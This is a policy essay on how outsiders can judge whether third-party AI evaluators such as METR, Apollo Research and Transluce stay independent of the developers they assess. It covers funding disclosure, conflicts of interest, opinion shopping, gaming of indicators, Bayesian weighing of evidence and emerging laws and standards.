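Disclosure helps readers only if it comes before they rely on the work. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without telling the public that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a set.

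Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that this had been a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There was no evidence that OpenAI had broken this agreement, but readers of the score needed to know the company could see most of the test.

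Epoch later published a much lower score for the released o3, which suggests that the funding had not stopped it from reporting unfavourable results. That doesn't excuse the earlier secrecy, because readers shouldn't have to wait for such a result to learn who paid the evaluator. An outsider can compare the date of each funding disclosure with the date of the first result that the funding could have affected.

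The questions on disclosure forms can also be too narrow. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 with a checklist for evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the checklist covers whether staff work for the developer during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, so METR correctly answered "No", though it also disclosed the discussions. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

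### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do that job.

Gyges began with personal relationships. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. He suggested that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which seems a good idea whether or not he is right about what the firm would find.

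Gyges also traced some of METR's money back towards Anthropic. METR had received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders had invested in Anthropic, had funded the programme. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but wrote that he could not prove it. Bak-Coleman thinks the public will reasonably distrust evaluators funded by charities whose donors also invest in AI companies, whether or not such an understanding existed.

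The essay makes a strong point that METR, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, could easily miss something important. A small staff would lower METR's detection rate, but it isn't evidence that METR hides what it finds.

Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR effectively conceded this in November when it wrote that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its regulator. But METR has not always wanted to be compared to a regulator. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight, and that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit.

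METR's conduct since the essay counts against the idea that these ties control what it publishes. In October it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and in November it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. It could have pleased Anthropic by reporting only that the risk was low, which it also believed. But METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five of its reviews. An evaluator protecting its access might do that, and so might one loyal to the public if the models were fairly safe. Gyges makes a convincing case that METR can't act as a regulator, but a much weaker one that it softens its findings.

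### Access after an unfavourable report

The dispute would be easier to settle if outsiders could see how a developer responds when an evaluator publishes unwelcome findings. The developer may maintain, expand or reduce the evaluator's access, or give the work to a rival evaluator. METR's record includes four recent cases.

| Unfavourable publication | What followed | Why the sequence is hard to read |
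|---|---|---|
| April 2025: METR complained of too little time to test OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 later that year | OpenAI could answer the complaint cheaply, by allowing more time |
| May 2026: METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate | Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October | METR had still agreed that the risk was very low |
| October 2026: METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI named METR an embedded assessor 25 days later | The two had probably been negotiating before the report came out |
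| November 2026: METR doubted that Anthropic was below its threshold | Too early to tell | Anthropic soon announced that it had met the threshold |

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* covered the complaint about o3. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) described the October report. That report came from an exercise METR had designed as a pilot for deeper access, so a further invitation was always possible.

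These cases suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic tolerate at least some criticism. They are weaker evidence about METR, because an evaluator can also keep its access by never publishing anything damaging. Suppose developers drop an evaluator after 30% of seriously damaging reports and after 5% of all others. An evaluator that publishes three seriously damaging reports in ten engagements has about a 24% chance of keeping its access throughout. One that publishes none has about a 60% chance, 2.5 times as high.

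Losing access after an unfavourable report is better evidence of loyalty to the public, because the evaluator lost something by publishing. It isn't conclusive, since the developer may have withdrawn access because it found the work poor or changed its plans, and an evaluator that already expected to lose the client risked little by publishing.

Developers also drop evaluators after favourable reports, so a fair test compares how often an evaluator is invited back after each kind of report. If an evaluator was invited back after eight of ten favourable reports but only five of ten unfavourable ones, the gap would look like punishment. With so few reports, however, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

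### Opinion shopping

Accounting researchers call it opinion shopping when a company chooses its auditor in order to get a better opinion. Early studies found that companies often changed auditors after a bad opinion but did not seem to get better ones afterwards, which suggested that shopping failed. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the opinion a company received should instead be compared with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. Companies that receive bad opinions are often in trouble, so they are likely to receive another from almost any auditor.

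Suppose a struggling company has a 70% chance of another warning if it keeps its auditor and a 55% chance if it changes. If 100 such companies change auditors, about 15 fewer will receive a warning than if they had all stayed. But about 55 will still receive one, and a researcher who looks only at that figure might wrongly conclude that changing was useless.

Lennox used data on British companies to estimate each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion with and without a change of auditor. He found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice, and concluded that they were successfully shopping for favourable opinions. A company can also shop by keeping its auditor because a new one would be stricter. The method's weakness is that only one of the two outcomes is observed for each company, so the result depends on how well the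 model predicts the other.

An AI developer that replaces its evaluator could be shopping for a milder report even if the new evaluator is critical, because the old one might have been harsher. Outsiders can check this in a way Lennox could not, because the old evaluator can test the model once it is public and publish its results for comparison with the new evaluator's. If the old evaluator repeatedly finds serious problems that the new one missed, the change looks more suspicious, provided that the released model is close enough to the one the new evaluator tested.

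American public companies have to announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. The departing auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer can stop inviting an evaluator without anyone having to explain why.

### Choosing embedded evaluators

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Choosing METR shows that OpenAI did not regard the previous month's criticism as disqualifying, but outsiders don't know whom OpenAI rejected, so they can't conclude from this choice that it welcomes critics generally.

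Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, according to Bak-Coleman, who notes that the AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Such work may be valuable, but it probably shouldn't count as independent evaluation.

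How much access assessors get matters as much as who they are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow scopes and could not read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

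Apollo's team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has previously done joint research with OpenAI on preventing scheming, so it has useful knowledge of the company but also a relationship worth preserving. Apollo had advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic did not name Apollo among its evaluators in October. The omission is little evidence of punishment, since 17 months had passed and Anthropic was still talking to several other organisations.

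According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will begin a six-week pilot in early December. They accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies devices and temporary workspace, and must approve each person. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which should help readers tell a timid evaluator from one that lacked access.

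Transluce and OpenAI also intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much to offer it next. If the report is harsh and the second assessment still goes ahead as planned, that will be mildly reassuring about OpenAI. If the second assessment is scaled back or never happens, outsiders should ask both organisations why. Agreeing its terms before the first report would have removed much of the pressure on Transluce to soften that report.

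### How evaluators and developers could game these indicators

Money can reach an evaluator through an intermediary. Suppose a charity provides $4 million of an evaluator's $10 million budget, and investors in one developer provided 60% of the charity's money. The evaluator's fee dependence on that developer is zero, but 24% of its budget can be traced to the developer's investors. The 24% figure overstates the developer's influence if the charity makes its own decisions, since investors can't easily take back money they have given away. Under Adan and colleagues' rule, such a grant counts as the evaluator's own money while it lasts. The evaluator faces pressure again when it needs a renewal, so readers should also know when its largest grants expire.

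Definitions can also leave gaps. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when donating, which excludes someone who resigned a month earlier and still holds millions of dollars in the company's shares. Asking large donors about their current shareholdings would close this gap, though some might stop giving rather than answer.

An evaluator can have several clients and still get all its revenue from AI developers. If five developers each supply 20%, its highest fee dependence is only 20%, but all five may prefer lenient evaluators, and it could lose several of them at once if it gained a reputation for harshness. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of revenue from all developers as well as the share from the largest. Adding small clients in other industries would lower both figures, but the evaluator would rely just as much on access to one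 developer's unreleased models.

Developers can make the record of access misleading by continuing to work with a critical evaluator but reducing its role. An outsider who recorded only whether METR was still working with a company would miss a reduction from six people to one, or from unreleased models to public ones. The record should include the number of staff, the length of the engagement, and the models and kinds of information available.

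An evaluator could also time its criticism, publishing mild reports while it seeks a new agreement and harsh ones only after signing or after the developer has dropped it. Its record would then include plenty of criticism and even a lost client, although it had never risked anything by criticising. Comparing the dates of its harsh reports with the start and end dates of its agreements would reveal this pattern, but few evaluators publish their agreement dates.

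## Combining the indicators and resisting gaming

An evaluator can appear brave in its record of access by timing its criticism carefully. But it would also have to look good on the other indicators, some of which are much harder to manipulate. The table lists the indicators roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Indicator | Can outsiders track it now? | Source of the data | Cost of faking a good result | New disclosure needed |
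|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections of its own work | Yes | Change logs and archived web pages | Very low, since anyone can find trivial errors to correct | None |
| Graded adverse findings | Yes | Evaluators' published reports | Low for mild criticism, high for rejecting a conclusion | None |
| Time taken to publish | Partly | Dates of releases and reports | Low | Date the evaluator submitted its draft |
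| Published share of engagements | Partly | System cards, announcements and evaluators' websites | Low while nobody has a full list | A register of engagements |
| Public disagreement with the developer | Partly | Both organisations' documents | Low on small points, high on a threshold or release | Precise claims from developers |
| Clean reports that later prove wrong | Rarely | Incident reports | Low if the evaluator keeps its conclusions vague | A list of overturned conclusions |
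| Scores just below danger thresholds | No | A few published scores | Moderate, since false scores would have to be spread out | Numerical thresholds set in advance |
| Veto and redaction terms | Partly | Statements in evaluators' reports | Moderate, since staff or the developer could expose a lie | The contract terms |
| Dependence on developers' money and resources | Partly | Funding pages and conflict-of-interest statements | Moderate, since the money needs an intermediary | Revenue shares, including free model use |
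| Access after an unfavourable report | Partly | Announcements by both sides | High if the evaluator loses an important client | Reasons for ending or reducing the work |
| Random repeat tests | No | None yet | Very high if someone else picks what to repeat | Private tasks and the same model version for a second evaluator |

Outsiders can fully track only two of these eleven indicators today, and those two are among the easiest to fake. Fully tracking the other nine would require new disclosures from evaluators, developers or both.

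### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Call an evaluator loyal if it serves the public and captured if it serves the developer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an evaluator is loyal after a reader has seen several signs:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ ...

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the share of loyal evaluators that show the sign divided by the share of captured ones that do. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that an evaluator is loyal and sees three signs, each twice as common among loyal evaluators. If the signs occur independently within each group, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If all three reflect one cause, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

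Several signs can have a common cause. An evaluator might disclose its funding, its publication terms and its staff's conflicts of interest because it once decided to fill in a standard checklist, in which case the three disclosures count as one piece of evidence. Signs can also overlap partly. If 90% of loyal evaluators that disclose their funding also disclose their terms, compared with 75% of captured ones, learning that an evaluator also discloses its terms multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2.

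If a captured evaluator can easily copy an indicator, such as a web page about its commitment to independence, that indicator has a likelihood ratio of about one and barely changes the odds that the evaluator serves the public.

Some signs that look good should lower the odds that an evaluator is loyal. Suppose a record with no overturned reports is 1.4 times as likely from a loyal evaluator as from a captured one, and never losing a client is 2.5 times as likely from a captured evaluator as from a loyal one. A reader who starts at even odds and knows only these two facts should move to odds of 1.4 ÷ 2.5, or 0.56 to 1, that the evaluator is loyal, which is a probability of about 36%.

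Nobody has measured these ratios for AI evaluators. In the study by Rajgopal and colleagues, a restatement, one of the best proxies they tested, roughly doubled the odds of an independence allegation, so a factor of two for every sign is probably generous. The starting odds also require judgment. Someone who began at 1 to 4 would reach only 2 to 1 after three independent signs. The Gujarat auditors were more honest under one arrangement than another, so it makes more sense to calculate the odds for one kind of engagement than for a whole organisation.

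### Goodhart's law and unmeasured work

Likelihood ratios also change once evaluators know that people are using them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to targets of all kinds.

Suppose 80% of evaluators loyal to the public and 40% of those captured by developers publish prominent corrections. A correction then doubles the odds that an evaluator is loyal. If funders start to reward corrections, captured evaluators will publish more of them, and once 80% do, a correction no longer helps distinguish the two groups. If 90% do, because they have more to prove, a correction becomes weak evidence of capture.

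Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They studied workers who divide their effort between tasks an employer can measure and tasks it can't. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the simplest version of the model, the worker chooses hours t₁ on the measured task and t₂ on the unmeasured one to maximise:

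w + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here w is a fixed wage, α is the bonus for each measured hour, and C is the personal cost of working, which depends only on total hours. An extra hour adds the same personal cost on either task but earns a bonus only on the measured one, so if α is even slightly above zero, the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task. If α is zero and the worker is still willing to put in some hours, they have no reason to favor either task and can divide those hours as the employer would like.

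An evaluator with 100 staff-days for an engagement might spend 70 investigating the model and 30 writing up what it finds. If readers reward it for the number of criticisms it publishes, it will be tempted to spend more days writing up minor problems and fewer looking for serious ones. Most evaluators care about their work, so they would not stop looking for serious problems entirely, even with this incentive.

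Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important part of a job may do better with weak incentives, or none, on the parts that can be measured. This suggests using the indicators to decide which evaluation reports deserve a closer look, and being wary of tying money or rankings to the indicators. Similarly, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

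### Trading one indicator against another

An evaluator can also improve the indicators people watch by letting others get worse. In this hypothetical example, each developer makes ten main safety claims per engagement:

| | Before anyone kept score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 20 | 20 |
| Published reports | 12 | 20 |
| Published criticisms | 36 | 100 |
| Criticisms that dispute a threshold or conclusion | 6 | 2 |
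| Main claims examined in each engagement | 8 | 3 |
| Share of all main claims with a published verdict | 48% | 30% |

The evaluator now publishes everything, and its average report contains five criticisms instead of three. But the criticisms are milder, and the narrower scope means the public learns about fewer of the claims, which probably suits the developers.

Multiplying the two indicators shows that the evaluator's gain on one was outweighed by its loss on the other. The evaluator used to publish 60% of its engagements and examine 80% of the claims in each, so the public got a verdict on 48% of the claims (0.6 × 0.8). It now publishes every engagement but examines only 30% of the claims in each, so the public gets a verdict on 30% (1.0 × 0.3). The calculation requires a list of the developer's main claims.

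Scope also includes how closely the evaluator could examine the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Model access ranges from black-box, where the evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs, to white-box, where it can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. Recording access, information and time would stop an evaluator from raising its published share with many quick black-box tests that look equal to longer work.

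An evaluator can also improve on one indicator while becoming less independent or less thorough in ways that are harder to detect. For example, it can refuse all fees but rely more heavily on one developer's private models, or publish sooner by testing less. Any fixed set of indicators will allow some trade-off like this, so whoever compiles the set should expect to add new indicators.

### Signs that stay costly to fake

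An indicator remains useful if a captured evaluator would lose more by showing it than it would gain in trust. Suppose an evaluator could attract an extra $1 million in grants by promising, before testing, to publish whatever it finds, but a client worth $3 million would leave after a damaging report. If the tests have a 50% chance of revealing something damaging, a captured evaluator that meant to keep the promise would expect to lose $1.5 million, so it would do better not to make it. An evaluator loyal to the public would have published anyway, so the promise costs it little unless developers avoid evaluators that make such promises.

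An evaluator's promise has to be specific enough that outsiders can show when it has been broken. SecureBio, the biosecurity evaluator, makes several useful commitments in its published principles: developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, it discloses whether it received funding for an assessment, and it publishes corrections and dated changes to the principles. But it promises an independent report only "for results where public disclosure is appropriate". Some exception is sensible, because its results could help someone make a weapon. But SecureBio decides what is appropriate, so an outsider could not show that a missing report broke the promise. SecureBio could mostly fix this by publishing a short statement that the report exists and naming the exception that applies.

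A stronger commitment would include the test plan. Under the protocol in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, evaluators submit their goals, methods and planned analysis to a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then explain every departure from the plan in the final report. This would make it harder to narrow the scope after an awkward early result, although an evaluator could still register a narrow plan.

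Random repeat tests are hard to fake, but they need funding, and a developer or evaluator with something to hide would prefer that they go unfunded. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund with a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies paying into the fund nor the original evaluators could veto.

They also suggest hiding simulated cases among evaluators' ordinary work to test their skill. Such cases could test loyalty too. If someone planted a known problem in each of 20 engagements, the problem rate would be 100%, so the share of engagements in which the evaluator reported the problem would equal its detection rate times its reporting rate. Of the two evaluators with identical records in the earlier example, A would report about six of the planted problems and B about 15. A's low score could still come from poor testing, so an inspector would have to check its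 files for problems it had found but not reported. The developer would also have to keep the planted problems secret, which it might not do if it liked the evaluator.

Losing a client costs an evaluator money almost by definition, but it makes a poor target. If funders rewarded evaluators for losing clients, evaluators could provoke disputes with unimportant clients, and sincere evaluators might end up with no access. Client losses work better as occasional evidence that nobody sets out to collect.

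The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. An evaluator with these protections would risk less by publishing such findings, so publishing them would be weaker evidence that it serves the public. The protections would still benefit the public, which needs the findings more than it needs evidence of the evaluator's motives.

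### The AEF-1 standard

Much of the missing data could come from routine disclosure in a common format. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues for a structured format that sets out an evaluation's key claims and the justification for each. The closest equivalent in use is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, published in December 2025. Its conditions include enough technical access to answer the evaluation's question, no financial or organisational control by the developer, and clear disclosure of conflicts of interest. According to the Forum, early adopters included METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

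These organisations also helped to write it. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, SecureBio describes itself as a co-developer, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed. Their involvement was useful because evaluators know which terms developers tend to resist, but they were also deciding which questions they would have to answer.

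Bak-Coleman criticised the checklist for ignoring recent employment, citing the case of the economist Tom Cunningham. Cunningham left his job as a data scientist at OpenAI for METR, then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. That report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. METR had disclosed it in its progress report, but someone reading only the risk report would not have seen it. Bak-Coleman also points out that American heart associations treat a panel member's ties to a competing company as relevant, and let that person join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

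He also argues that AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's hope of future access, which may be the strongest pressure on an evaluator. A checklist can only record that a developer has offered further work. Completed checklists would still be useful data. If every evaluator answered the same questions for every engagement, outsiders could compare hundreds of answers instead of searching through footnotes.

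### Assurance levels and "insufficient evidence"

A clean report is more informative if the evaluator could have found a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What it involves | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and speaks mainly about particular systems | The peak of existing practice |
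| 2 | More non-public access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work inside Anthropic since then has probably gone beyond level 1 in some respects. The levels help readers estimate the detection rate, but they don't measure the auditor's loyalty. Even a level 4 audit protects readers only against deception by the company, because a captured auditor with perfect access could still leave things out.

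To address that problem, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want funders to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, which would come close to rating the auditors. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so at least some evaluators accept the idea in principle.

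Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. One of their best proposals is that an evaluator should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Suppose an evaluator examines ten claims, confirms five, refutes one and can't assess the other four because the developer withheld data. If "no problem found" counts as a pass, the developer passes on nine claims. With the extra category, it passes on five and no longer benefits from withholding the data.

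The new "insufficient evidence" category could itself be gamed, because a timid evaluator could use it to avoid an adverse finding that the evidence already supported. Kalkar and colleagues would require the evaluator to record each request for more information and the reason for it, so a reader could check whether it had really tried to get the evidence. An evaluator that reported insufficient evidence on four claims but had requested data on only one would need to explain why it hadn't requested data on the other three.

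The category works best when developers make testable claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would verify or falsify in public reports. That would also give outsiders the precise statements they need to track disagreements.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an oversight body would receive the full reports and review a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed engagements, much as the PCAOB inspects audits. The public would see only a structured summary. Most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, and this might be quicker to build.

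### What laws and codes require so far

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice. Signatories also agree to give the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, or to explain why they used none. The public may get only a summary of these reports. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should count as qualified and independent.

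American states have moved faster on evaluators themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which helps outsiders list known engagements. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation up to October 2026 is the source for most of the newer measures below.

| Measure | Status | What it could add to the record |
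|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A voluntary designation for evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | A public register of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved verification organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
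| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessments of the largest developers every six months |

The Illinois law could change the most, because outsiders can learn much more from a missing report when they know that one is due. California's register will list auditors, which is less useful than a list of audits. Connecticut's pilot is risky because a company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases, which makes a favourable verdict more valuable and a lenient evaluator more attractive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

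As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these measures would make evaluators disclose what share of their work is unpublished, their contract terms or how often developers invited them back.

### The case against scoring evaluators

Scoring could penalize the evaluators that disclose the most. Critics know about one METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, the November redactions and the stolen access key because METR disclosed them. An evaluator that kept such things private would give critics far less evidence to use against it, and METR's rivals may have noticed that.

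A missing answer should count as an unfavourable one, so that evaluators don't gain by withholding information. Suppose a candid evaluator answers all ten questions on a disclosure form, two of them unfavourably, while a secretive one answers only four, all favourably. If only the answers given are counted, the secretive evaluator looks better because it has no unfavourable answers and the candid one has two. Counting its six blanks as unfavourable makes it look worse. If a contract bars an evaluator from answering, the evaluator should be able to say so on the form, and the blank should then count against the developer as well.

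A more serious objection is that developers would respond by granting evaluators less access. Many evaluations are voluntary, and a developer that sees evaluators competing to look tough may do without them. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that too little confidentiality protection deters companies from opening up, while too much lets them suppress findings.

Some loss of access would be worth accepting. In 20 engagements, evaluator A from the earlier example finds six problems and publishes three. Suppose scoring raised its reporting rate from 50% to 80% but led it to lose five engagements. It would find 4.5 problems on average and publish 3.6, so the public would learn more. A would publish fewer problems than before only if it lost more than 37.5% of its engagements. But developers can fix problems they hear about privately, and they would now hear about fewer. If A's private advice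 usually leads to fixes, scoring could make the models less safe even though A published a larger share of the problems it found.

Nobody knows how strongly developers would react. They also have reasons to want a credible evaluator, because a clean report from one that has rejected other companies' claims should do more to reassure customers and governments. Most of the missing data would not expose trade secrets. A developer loses little if the public learns when an engagement started, who could veto the report and how long the tests lasted.

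Scores could also help developers find the most lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top credit rating from one agency would go to another. Legal duties like those in Illinois stop a developer from refusing every evaluator, but not necessarily from choosing a lenient one. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the administrator of the common fund would assign the evaluator, and the developer could object only on the grounds of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
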